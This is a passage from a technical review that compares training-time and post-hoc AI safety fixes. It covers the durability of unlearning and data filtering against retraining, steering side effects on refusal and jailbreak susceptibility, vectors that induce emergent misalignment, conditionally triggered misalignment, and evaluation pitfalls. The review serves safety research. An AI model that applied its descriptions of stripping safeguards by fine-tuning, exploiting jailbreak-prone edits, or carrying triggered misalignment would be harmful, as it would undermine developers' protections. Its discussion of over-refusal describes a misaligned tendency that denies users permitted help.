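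The study did not test steering, ablation or weight edits, so it can't show whether a post-hoc edit would do better. There is reason to doubt that it would. Suppose a developer finds that subtracting 4 along an "evil" direction is enough on ordinary questions. If a Python prompt pushes the activations 4 further along that direction, the same subtraction leaves the model as misaligned as it was on ordinary questions before the fix. Ablation, which sets the component along that direction to zero, would avoid this problem, but only if the trigger works through the direction the developer removed.

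Finding the direction may be harder too. The best edits against emergent misalignment used directions computed from a misaligned model. A conditionally misaligned model gives almost no bad answers to ordinary questions, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger has little data for computing a direction. The Hitler experiment also suggests that combining methods can be risky, since a protective system prompt added to an inoculated model can act as a trigger.

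### Knowledge the model never learned

The best evidence for intervening during training comes from attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Unlearning methods applied to a finished model can pass the same tests as methods applied during pretraining, but the model usually regains the knowledge sooner when someone trains it on the subject.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) explains why unlearning need not last. Let θ be the model's weights after unlearning, L the loss on the forbidden material and g the gradient of that loss. An attacker who takes one small training step of size η moves the weights to θ − ηg, and to first order the loss becomes

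L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖²

Ordinary unlearning raises the loss L(θ), which is what a test run right after unlearning measures. It does not limit g, which determines how fast the loss falls during retraining. Two models with the same loss can therefore need very different amounts of retraining to recover the knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared filtering the pretraining data with applying unlearning to a finished model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, taking out every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. A more selective version ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier to determine which to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

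The comparison model was trained on unfiltered data and then edited with circuit breaking, which uses LoRA to scramble the model's activations on harmful text. Initially, circuit breaking and data filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

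O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on biology papers related to those threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' performance on the threat questions. A company that fine-tuned the circuit-broken model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove the safeguard without knowing it.

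A filter has to decide which documents are dangerous, and it makes mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to reduce the cost of those mistakes with selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treated the training data in three ways:

1. When the text is clearly about the unwanted subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
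2. When the text is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. When the label is uncertain, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. This post-hoc edit takes little compute, but it works only because training has put the knowledge in those weights. Mislabelled documents do less harm than they would with a filter, because the reserved weights tend to absorb text on their subject even without a label.

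Shilov and colleagues tested gradient masking by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained it on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. This took 350 steps, which included 92 million tokens of biology. A filter that removed only biology lasted 325 steps, and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science lasted 350. RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP tests, lasted 50 steps.

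Gradient masking was therefore no more durable than the strict filter. The masked model kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. It was also slightly worse overall, which could by itself slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early to match its general performance, the difference from the biology-only filter disappeared later in the retraining.

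*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to removable modules for several subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity. In models with 800 million weights, removing a module resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while a short fine-tune mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training. The researchers also tried a simpler approach, in which they trained the base model without the sensitive subjects and added each one later as an optional LoRA adapter. It did about as well as the modules in this test.

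### Why the amounts differ so much

The number of tokens a safeguard withstands depends heavily on the test. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and then retrained their models on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. In their model with about a billion weights, filtering lasted only 0.10 million tokens:

| Method | O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Shilov and colleagues, 254 million weights | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion weights |
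|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | Less than a tenth of filtering | 13 million tokens | 0.15 million, on top of filtering |
| Filtering | Up to about 300 million | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Gradient masking | Not tested | 92 million | Not tested |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | Not tested | Not tested | 2.09 million |

Part of the gap probably comes from the stopping criterion. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training once a model predicted PubMed text as well as their unfiltered model, which had learned its medicine from educational web pages. Training directly on PubMed may reach that level quickly just by teaching the model the style of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate and schedule that reached that level with the fewest tokens. Because of these choices, only comparisons within a column are very informative.

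Their own method combines filtering with suppression. Every 50 pretraining steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The combination lasted about 20 times as long as filtering alone and 14 times as long as filtering followed by RMU. At 113 million weights, it lasted only three times as long as filtering alone, so the advantage grew with model size. But retraining eventually undid every method they tried, and even 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining.

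These studies compare pretraining with unlearning methods that are a kind of fine-tuning. None of them tested a steering vector, a weight projection or a prompt. Someone who has the weights could remove a prompt or an output filter without any fine-tuning. A weight projection might last longer.

The results also apply more to knowledge than to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering toxic text out of the training data did not reliably make models safer. When they tested some of those models, filtering did not consistently protect against fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment looks more like a tendency, so the durability of filtering is weak evidence about training-time defences against it.

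### Public weights and rented models

Durability matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model and the developer can't recall or fix the copies. A safeguard that lasts only 50 training steps offers almost no protection against someone trying to recover the knowledge, and customers who fine-tune the model for other purposes may remove the safeguard by accident.

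Even filtering only makes attacks harder. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they note that a person who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect the training data to be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. If the information is easy to find, an attacker can also skip the retraining and put it in the prompt, because filtered models could still use a relevant passage supplied there. Circuit breaking resisted this second method, but no combination of defences resisted fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

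Durability matters much less when users can reach a model only through an API. Outsiders can then retrain the model only if the company offers fine-tuning, and the company can test the result before anyone uses it. Where the software allows it, Glass and colleagues recommend steering the model at inference rather than editing its weights, because the developer can compute a new steering vector after each fine-tune.

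The training-time option also costs much more for a company that already has a finished model. That company would have to pretrain again from the start to get the same protection, whereas a filter adds less than 1% to the computing bill for a company about to pretrain a model.

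## What cheap fixes damage

Even a fix that lasts can make a model worse at something else. The model may lose capability and get more questions wrong, or lose coherence and start to ramble. Its other safety behaviours may also change, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Researchers often check for only one of these kinds of damage, so they can miss the others.

### What the usual tests miss

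To check for lost capability, most researchers use MMLU or GSM8K. MMLU only requires the model to pick a letter, so the score can hold steady while longer answers get much worse. GSM8K requires a written solution, but the score also depends on its format. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) measured 0% on GSM8K for Gemma-2-2B before any steering, mainly because the model ignored the formatting instructions. A score of zero can't fall, so they had to grade the answers more leniently to check for damage. A score can also drop when the model has lost no knowledge, as HellaSwag accuracy did when Thaker and colleagues added a prompt.

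Coherence scores come from a judge model or from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Gibberish has high perplexity, but a fluent answer to the wrong question may not. A model that refuses every request can also get a high coherence score.

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. As with a filter, researchers also need to report the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

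Goyal and Daumé also check whether the model's related safety behaviour survives an attack. Of the 12 earlier steering papers they reviewed, eight measured coherence or general performance, two measured a closely related behaviour, and none tested that behaviour under attack.

They then ran all these checks on vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They tested five ways of building the edit, and their training examples included refusals of truly harmful requests, to preserve that behaviour. The table gives the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points:

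| Model | MMLU | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8 to +3 | −10 to +1 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −29 to −1 | −3 to +5 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8 to +2 | −8 to +1 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −1 to 0 | +4 | −16 to −10 |

Most of the edits would pass tests of general knowledge and of whether the model refuses undisguised harmful requests, but all of them made the model easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé found that when a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, the request's activations resemble those of a harmless one. This likely explains why the edits make jailbreaks easier, because a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests would also encourage it to answer the disguised one.

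The edit that lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points also made its text far less fluent. It reduced safety on jailbreaks by 5 points, the smallest loss in the table, and raised safety on plain harmful requests by 5 points. The damage may have made the model worse at writing harmful answers.

### How strength trades control for usefulness

Increasing an edit's strength usually increases both control and damage. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) measures both effects on one scale. It defines preference as the model's tendency towards a target concept, such as praise in a restaurant review, and utility as its ability to write a coherent answer that does the task. A readable review therefore has high utility whether it praises the food or complains about it.

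For each question, they prepare two matching answers, A₊ with the concept and A₋ without it. They assume that the probability of each answer is a product of two parts:

P(A₊) = P(useful) × P(concept)

P(A₋) = P(useful) × P(no concept)

The probabilities of "concept" and "no concept" add up to 1. Dividing one equation by the other therefore cancels the usefulness, and adding them cancels the preference:

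preference log-odds = log [P(A₊) ÷ P(A₋)]

utility log-odds = log [U ÷ (1 − U)], where U = P(A₊) + P(A₋)

Suppose a model gives the positive review a probability of 0.06 and the negative one 0.02. The preference log-odds are log 3, or 1.10, and the utility log-odds are log (0.08 ÷ 0.92), or −2.44. If steering changes the two probabilities to 0.03 and 0.001, preference rises to 3.40 and utility falls to −3.44. The model now favours the positive review much more strongly, but is less likely to write either sensible review.

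This measure of utility is narrow because it counts only two prepared answers. If steering led the model to write a third review that was just as good, the model's measured utility would still fall.

Xu and colleagues tested steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct changes to one set of weights on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They multiplied each change by a range of strengths and found similar curves for all three. Preference rises roughly linearly with strength at first, then levels off. Utility is usually highest near a strength of zero and falls in either direction, although a small nonzero strength sometimes improves it slightly.

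Their explanation is that a model's activations on ordinary text stay close to a limited region of the activation space, which they call a manifold. The later layers learned to process activations from that region. A small push along a concept's direction stays near it, but a large one moves the activations to places where the later layers no longer work reliably. They represent this with a validity factor D, which is close to 1 near the region and shrinks with distance:

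D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² ÷ L]^(−p)

Here m is the strength, m₀ is the strength at which the activations are closest to the region, and L and p control how quickly validity falls. The two log-odds are then

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

where α measures how well the push lines up with the concept and the other letters are constants. Strength can raise preference directly through αm, but it affects utility only through D. The following example uses m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = ½, α = 1 and β′ = 5, with the remaining constants at zero:

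| Strength | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 1.21 |

Increasing the edit's strength from 0 to 1 raises preference by 0.89 and lowers utility by 0.53. Increasing it from 4 to 8 raises preference by only 0.15 and lowers utility by 1.03. A developer who keeps increasing the strength to remove the last few bad answers may therefore cause most of the utility loss for very little gain in preference.

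The formulas fit the measurements closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 would be a perfect fit). But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, because Xu and colleagues fit positive and negative strengths separately. The close fit shows that the formula can match the shape of the data, but it is weaker evidence that distance from a manifold causes the damage. Xu and colleagues also assume that preference and usefulness are independent, which is doubtful for safety. When a model refuses a harmless request, it both shows a preference and fails at the task. They mainly studied attributes such as sentiment and style, and they list safety-critical content among the areas that still need work.

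The amount of damage also depends on how researchers build the vector. Xu and colleagues tested ten concepts from AxBench, combining concept, instruction following and fluency into a single score from 0 to 2. In Gemma, a difference-of-means vector scored 1.06, while the best trained vector and the best LoRA both scored 1.65. Each concept had only eight test questions, but the gap suggests that much of the damage comes from using a crude vector rather than from steering itself.

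### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector can change how often a model refuses requests even when it targets a behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights towards a range of traits and opinions, and gave them harmful requests, some with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the behaviour and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

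The name of the behaviour a vector steered towards did not reliably predict whether it would make models easier to attack. For instance, steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them harder to attack. The vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. If v is the steering vector and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, adding αv moves the activations by α(v·r) along r. In tests with one type of jailbreak, the cosine similarity between v and r explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

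A vector that pointed partly towards refusal made models safer against attacks, but it also made them refuse many more harmless questions. Part of its apparent safety benefit therefore came from a general tendency to refuse.

Li and colleagues found that subtracting the overlap from the vector before using it removed only 11% to 25% of the average change in attack success. Models may represent refusal along several directions, and later layers may recreate the subtracted part.

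Two members of the same group then searched for a better direction to subtract. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use gradient descent to find one that restores the model's refusals. They set limits on how much the subtraction may weaken the intended steering effect or increase false refusals. The model's weights stay as they are. The table gives average attack success over three steered behaviours and seven attack conditions:

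| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction subtracted | Learned direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors had between 88% and 113% of the original steering effect. False refusals hardly changed on ordinary instructions, but on harmless borderline questions they rose by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vector. Much of steering's harm to safety is therefore avoidable, although searching for a corrected vector takes more data and computation than a plain difference of means.

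One of their control experiments shows why the limits are necessary. When they removed both limits for one behaviour in Llama, attack success fell to 0.7 points below the unsteered model's, their best result in that test. But false refusals rose by 50 points, and the model refused so often that the intended behaviour largely disappeared.

Steering can disturb behaviours other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three small models and measured changes in nine areas, from bias and hallucination to reasoning. For each edit, they calculated the root mean square of the changes outside the target area. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours (such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting) and moral and political judgments changed by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two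 models, so a reasoning test alone would have missed most of the side effects.

Squaring makes an improvement count the same as a loss, so these averages measure the size of the changes, not how harmful they were. They also include edits that deliberately suppress refusal, which nobody would use as a safety fix. Edits with a good purpose had odd effects too. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers up to 25% to the right and another's up to 28% to the left.

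Siu and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard, rejecting any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against hallucination or refusal worked better, but the side effects often more than doubled.

### An audit of preventative steering

These studies all steer a finished model. Preventative steering acts only during fine-tuning, so it might avoid such side effects. Tang and colleagues tested this on three models, using vectors for hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned each model on data that displays the trait, with steering strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3 in steps of 0.25. They then measured the trait, coherence, and scores on MMLU and three safety benchmarks.

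MMLU moved by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. By the usual checks, the method had done no damage. Attack success on HarmBench, however, changed a great deal with the hallucination vector:

| Model | Hallucination: attack success, strength 0 to 3 | Hallucination: trait at strength 3 | Sycophancy: attack success, strength 0 to 3 | Sycophancy: trait at strength 3 |
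|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% to 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% to 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% to 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% to 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% to 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% to 48% | 76.4% |

After fine-tuning without the vector, trait scores were between 89% and 100%. The hallucination vector therefore changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination, the trait it was meant to prevent. Most of the change in safety happened at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. Llama's attack success was lowest, at 14.5%, at a strength of 2.25 and rose at higher strengths.

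The fine-tuning data probably explains much of this. At strength 0, attack success in Qwen2.5-7B was 72% after training on the hallucination data and 20% after training on the sycophancy data, with similar gaps in the other two models. The hallucination data seems to have weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may have prevented most of that loss. Tang and colleagues did not measure attack success in the original models, so it is unclear whether the vector preserved the original refusals or made the models refuse more than they originally did.

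They also left out the rate of false refusals, so some of the fall to 4.4% could come from the model becoming too cautious. Results on XSTest, the third safety benchmark, give some reason to doubt that the model refused everything. Even at high strengths, Qwen2.5-7B complied with roughly 25% to 30% of the benchmark's unsafe requests, and Qwen2.5-14B with 37% to 43%.

The sycophancy vector caused smaller changes, and the results varied by benchmark. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose by 3.7 points, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change overall, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Qwen could appear safer, less safe or unchanged, depending on the benchmark.

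The audit also tested inference-time steering. Every trait score fell below 6%, and coherence fell sharply only in the Llama hallucination test mentioned earlier, to 40%. Preventative steering left trait scores between 28% and 95%, but the two methods can't be ranked on these results because they started from different models. Tang and colleagues applied inference-time steering to the original models, whose trait scores were already between 4% and 34%, while preventative steering had to work against training data that pushed the scores to nearly 100%. It is also unclear which method has worse side effects, because the researchers ran MMLU and the safety benchmarks only for preventative steering.

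Every figure comes from a single run, so small differences, including most of those for sycophancy, could be chance. The drops of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are less likely to be chance, since they appeared in all three models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers scaled the layer choice from the smaller Qwen instead of searching for the best layer.

### Steering that causes misalignment

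A vector can also make a healthy model misbehave. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned six models on insecure code, turned the resulting change in activations into a vector, and added it to the original models. They then gave all the versions harmful requests from two benchmarks and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent. These are the rates on StrongREJECT for four of the models:

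| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The vector produced more coherent harmful answers than fine-tuning did in all six models and on both benchmarks. Cao and colleagues also describe the steered models' answers as more readable, partly because the steered Qwen3.5-27B had a "semantic" score of 10, compared with 69 for the fine-tuned one. But that score measures how much unrequested code an answer contains, so the difference mainly shows that the steered model brought up code less often.

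Their tests measure whether a model complies with openly harmful requests, which is slightly different from emergent misalignment as other researchers use the term. Betley and colleagues asked mostly harmless questions and got malicious answers. Fine-tuning also did not raise Llama's harmful answers on StrongREJECT, yet the vector from that fine-tune raised them about ninefold. The vector may have disrupted Llama's refusals in some general way instead of transferring a misaligned disposition.

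When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of the edit in Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers stayed rare at first, rose sharply past a threshold, and fell back to almost zero at very high strengths. The trade-off between preference and utility would explain the final drop, since a very strong edit probably destroys coherence. Their rate of harmful answers includes incoherent answers in the total, so a model that writes only nonsense scores 0%, the same as one that refuses every request.

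The vector came from a model trained to be harmful, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary safety vectors cause misalignment. But it shows that a small fixed change can spread bad behaviour as widely as fine-tuning can. A developer who plans to repair a model by subtracting such a vector has to get the sign right.

### What training costs

Training-time methods also cause damage, which researchers call an alignment tax or a safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning alone. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies that found a trade-off between safety training and reasoning. The loss can be large, as when SafeChain lowered a Llama model's maths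 accuracy from 88% to 63%.

The loss in capability varies widely. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that it depends on how researchers train and test the model, and that the evidence does not justify assuming a loss is unavoidable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic data to the pretraining mix, reports only a "marginal effect" on general capabilities. The effect of edits also varies. Steer2Edit lowered one model's utility by 0.6 points and another's by 16.

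These definitions of the tax also leave out other safety behaviours. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback made models more sycophantic, more politically biased or less truthful. Training can also leave the model without the narrow skill that the developer wanted it to learn, which may have happened when Nadaf removed the persona subspace. Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they scaled up LoRA and weight updates, so a developer can't avoid it just by choosing training over steering.

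The practical advantage of steering is that a developer can turn it down or apply it only to some requests, whereas the side effects of training are in the weights and can affect any request. When Siu and colleagues steered only on prompts that resembled a chosen type, they usually kept most of the benefit with fewer side effects. This worked poorly for bias, because the bias prompts looked too much like ordinary ones and the steering came on too often.

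The published performance losses are hard to compare directly because they are measured from different starting models. The alignment tax is measured against the same model before safety training. Most of these steering studies start from models that have already had safety training, so any loss from the edit adds to the alignment tax.

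## What a fair comparison requires

A published baseline result can change when someone puts more work into the losing method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model bring a chosen concept, such as baseball, into its answers. On Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) contested the result for sparse autoencoders but not the one for prompting.

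### Sparse autoencoders and AxBench

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that BLOCK-EM uses to find features, has two parts. Its encoder turns a token's activations x into a much longer list of feature values z, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty for each non-zero value in z, so the network learns to reconstruct x accurately from few features. In the autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used, only about 10 of 131,000 features are active on a typical token. Each row of W₂ is a direction in the model's activations, and ideally each direction represents one concept.

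To steer with feature f, they set its value to a strength α, decode the list, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the change to that one feature cancels:

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

where z_f is the feature's original value and d_f is its direction. This is ordinary steering, except that the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. If the feature starts at 3 and α is 100, the edit adds 97 times the direction.

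Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out which feature goes with which concept. A language model generated the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website. Jørgensen and Hansen made their own labels using 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for features that were active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on other posts.

AxBench rates each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered correctly and added a warning about drinking. The response received ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. With a "China" feature, the model answered a question about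 sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and scored zero because it ignored the question.

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Existing Neuronpedia labels | Tags matched to features |
| Features | From the existing lists | The 50 best matches |
| Strength | One value for all features | The best of 20 values for each feature |
| Result for sparse autoencoders | Behind simple baselines | Close to the LoRA score in *AxBench*, behind prompting |

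In Jørgensen and Hansen's graphs, several forums reach the level of LoRA. Other work suggests that the choice of features matters. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench from choosing features by their effect on the model's output rather than by the text that activates them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested 90 autoencoders and found only a weak link between how interpretable they were and how well they steered (rank correlation of about 0.3).

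The evidence that the method ties with LoRA is weaker than the evidence that it improves steering. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who measured it on different concepts and layers. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Keeping the 50 best matches also favours concepts that the autoencoder represents well, while a developer usually needs one particular concept. The method also didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

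Wu and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders with weak labels and a shared strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the autoencoders carefully but did not retrain the LoRA. Neither paper shows how the two methods would compare if both were tuned equally carefully.

Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That's a reasonable complaint for someone studying activations, but not for a developer choosing a safety fix, since the model has already been trained to follow instructions and prompting it requires no further training.

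### The same model and the same effort

A training-time method and a post-hoc edit should start from the same original model and data, which was not the case for the two forms of steering that Tang and colleagues tested.

Both fixes need testing on several random seeds, even with the same recipe, because fine-tuning also depends on random choices such as the order of the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code with two seeds and compared each run with training on secure code. On a scale of 0 to 10, the insecure version scored 0.99 points lower for alignment with one seed and 2.06 lower with the other. Only the second difference was statistically significant. Researchers who tested the training method on one seed and the edit on the other could mistake this variation for an effect of the method.

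Tuning effort is harder to match. The feature search in BLOCK-EM tests 500 features in two models on 44 prompts, which produces 44,000 answers before the researchers start adjusting strengths for individual features. A steering baseline that tries two vectors has had much less tuning. Matching compute wouldn't equalize the effort, because a prompt has no layers or learning rate to search over. A workable rule would be to give each method the same tuning questions and a similar number of attempts, and to publish how many settings the researchers tried.

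The tuning questions also have to be different from the test questions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the two separate and found that, at high penalties, their method did better on the prompts used to choose the features than on new ones. A baseline tuned on the test questions would have the same unfair advantage.

### Curves instead of single points

Almost every fix has a strength setting, and that setting can determine which method performs better. For example, BLOCK-EM left 21% of answers misaligned with negligible incoherence at a penalty strength of λ = 10³, and 2.8% misaligned with 12% incoherent at λ = 10⁵. A hypothetical steering baseline that left 10% misaligned and 5% incoherent would have less misalignment but more incoherence than BLOCK-EM at the weaker penalty, and more misalignment but less incoherence at the stronger one. A researcher could truthfully report either method as safer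 by choosing which penalty strength to show.

To compare them fairly, the researcher would run both methods at many strengths, find the penalty that also gives 5% incoherence, and compare the misalignment rates at that point. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, make the same argument about methods of attacking models. They say a comparison should fix either the attacker's budget or the success rate, and that if it fixes neither, the result is often uninterpretable unless one method is better in every respect.

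Even with a complete curve, a fair comparison requires deciding how bad an incoherent answer is. If each misaligned answer counts as 1 and each incoherent one as w, the total per hundred answers is 21 for the weaker penalty, treating its negligible incoherence as zero, and 2.8 + 12w for the stronger one. The two totals are equal when w is about 1.5. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compare methods by the plain sum of the two rates, which sets w to 1 and favours the stronger penalty. But when they chose features, they rejected any steering strength that made more than 10% of answers incoherent. Applying the same limit to the finished model would rule out the stronger penalty, which makes 12% of answers incoherent.

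A curve for each method, like those Ustaomeroglu and Qu plotted, shows these choices to readers, whose priorities may differ from the researchers'.

### Controls and measurements

A random direction of the same length helps to show whether an edit works because it targets the trait or because any disturbance of that size would have changed the answers. For ablation, the random direction should also carry a similar share of the activations, which Nadaf's random subspace did not. Another useful control is to shuffle the signs of the chosen features, so that the penalty pushes some of them the wrong way. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu did this, the penalty became less effective, which supports their claim that the direction of each change matters as well as the choice of features.

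Training needs a control too, such as the fine-tunes on unrelated data in the honesty experiments.

A comparison also needs more than one measure of safety. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and ran several tests on the result:

| Test (higher is safer) | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 50.0% | 26.9% |
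| TruthfulQA | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Their own alignment questions | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing StrongREJECT's harmful requests | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Testing this model only with StrongREJECT would have revealed almost nothing wrong, and any fix would have seemed unnecessary. Of the 15 open-model runs that showed general misalignment or untruthfulness, only five showed both.

Beyer and colleagues add that researchers who propose defences often test for lost capability but not for false refusals. They consider this one of the easier gaps to close, because checking whether a model refuses a harmless request takes only one response and no search for a successful attack.

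Judge models add errors of their own. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. A fix can change a model's style enough to cause errors in a judge not trained on such answers. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and reading at least a small sample, such as 100 answers, by hand.

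Small details of the set-up can affect the results more than the fix being tested. A standard automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 77% of the time with the developer's recommended template and system message, 85% with another common template, and 47% with no system message. An accidental difference in the system message could therefore produce a 30-point gap between two identical models. This risk is particularly high for prompt baselines because they change the system message on purpose, so the researcher has to hold the rest of the message constant.

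Many safety tests are also too small to establish the differences reported from them. Common test sets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Two methods tested on independent samples of that size would have to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be clearly more than chance. Comparing low rates takes even more data. Telling 3% misaligned answers from 5% takes roughly 740 independent answers per method, and repeated answers to the same eight questions are not independent.

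### Threat models and costs

The right comparison depends on whom the fix is meant to stop. An ordinary user asks a question once, but a determined one can ask it 100 times. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is then about 63%. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate single-try attacks from those that allow many tries. They also object to testing only the model's most probable answer, because real services usually sample from several possible answers.

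A defence that works against the attack its developers had in mind can still be weak against others. R2D2, a model trained to resist an automated attack called GCG, held up fairly well against similar attacks but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Similarly, a model treated for emergent misalignment can pass the usual test questions but fail when a prompt resembles the training data.

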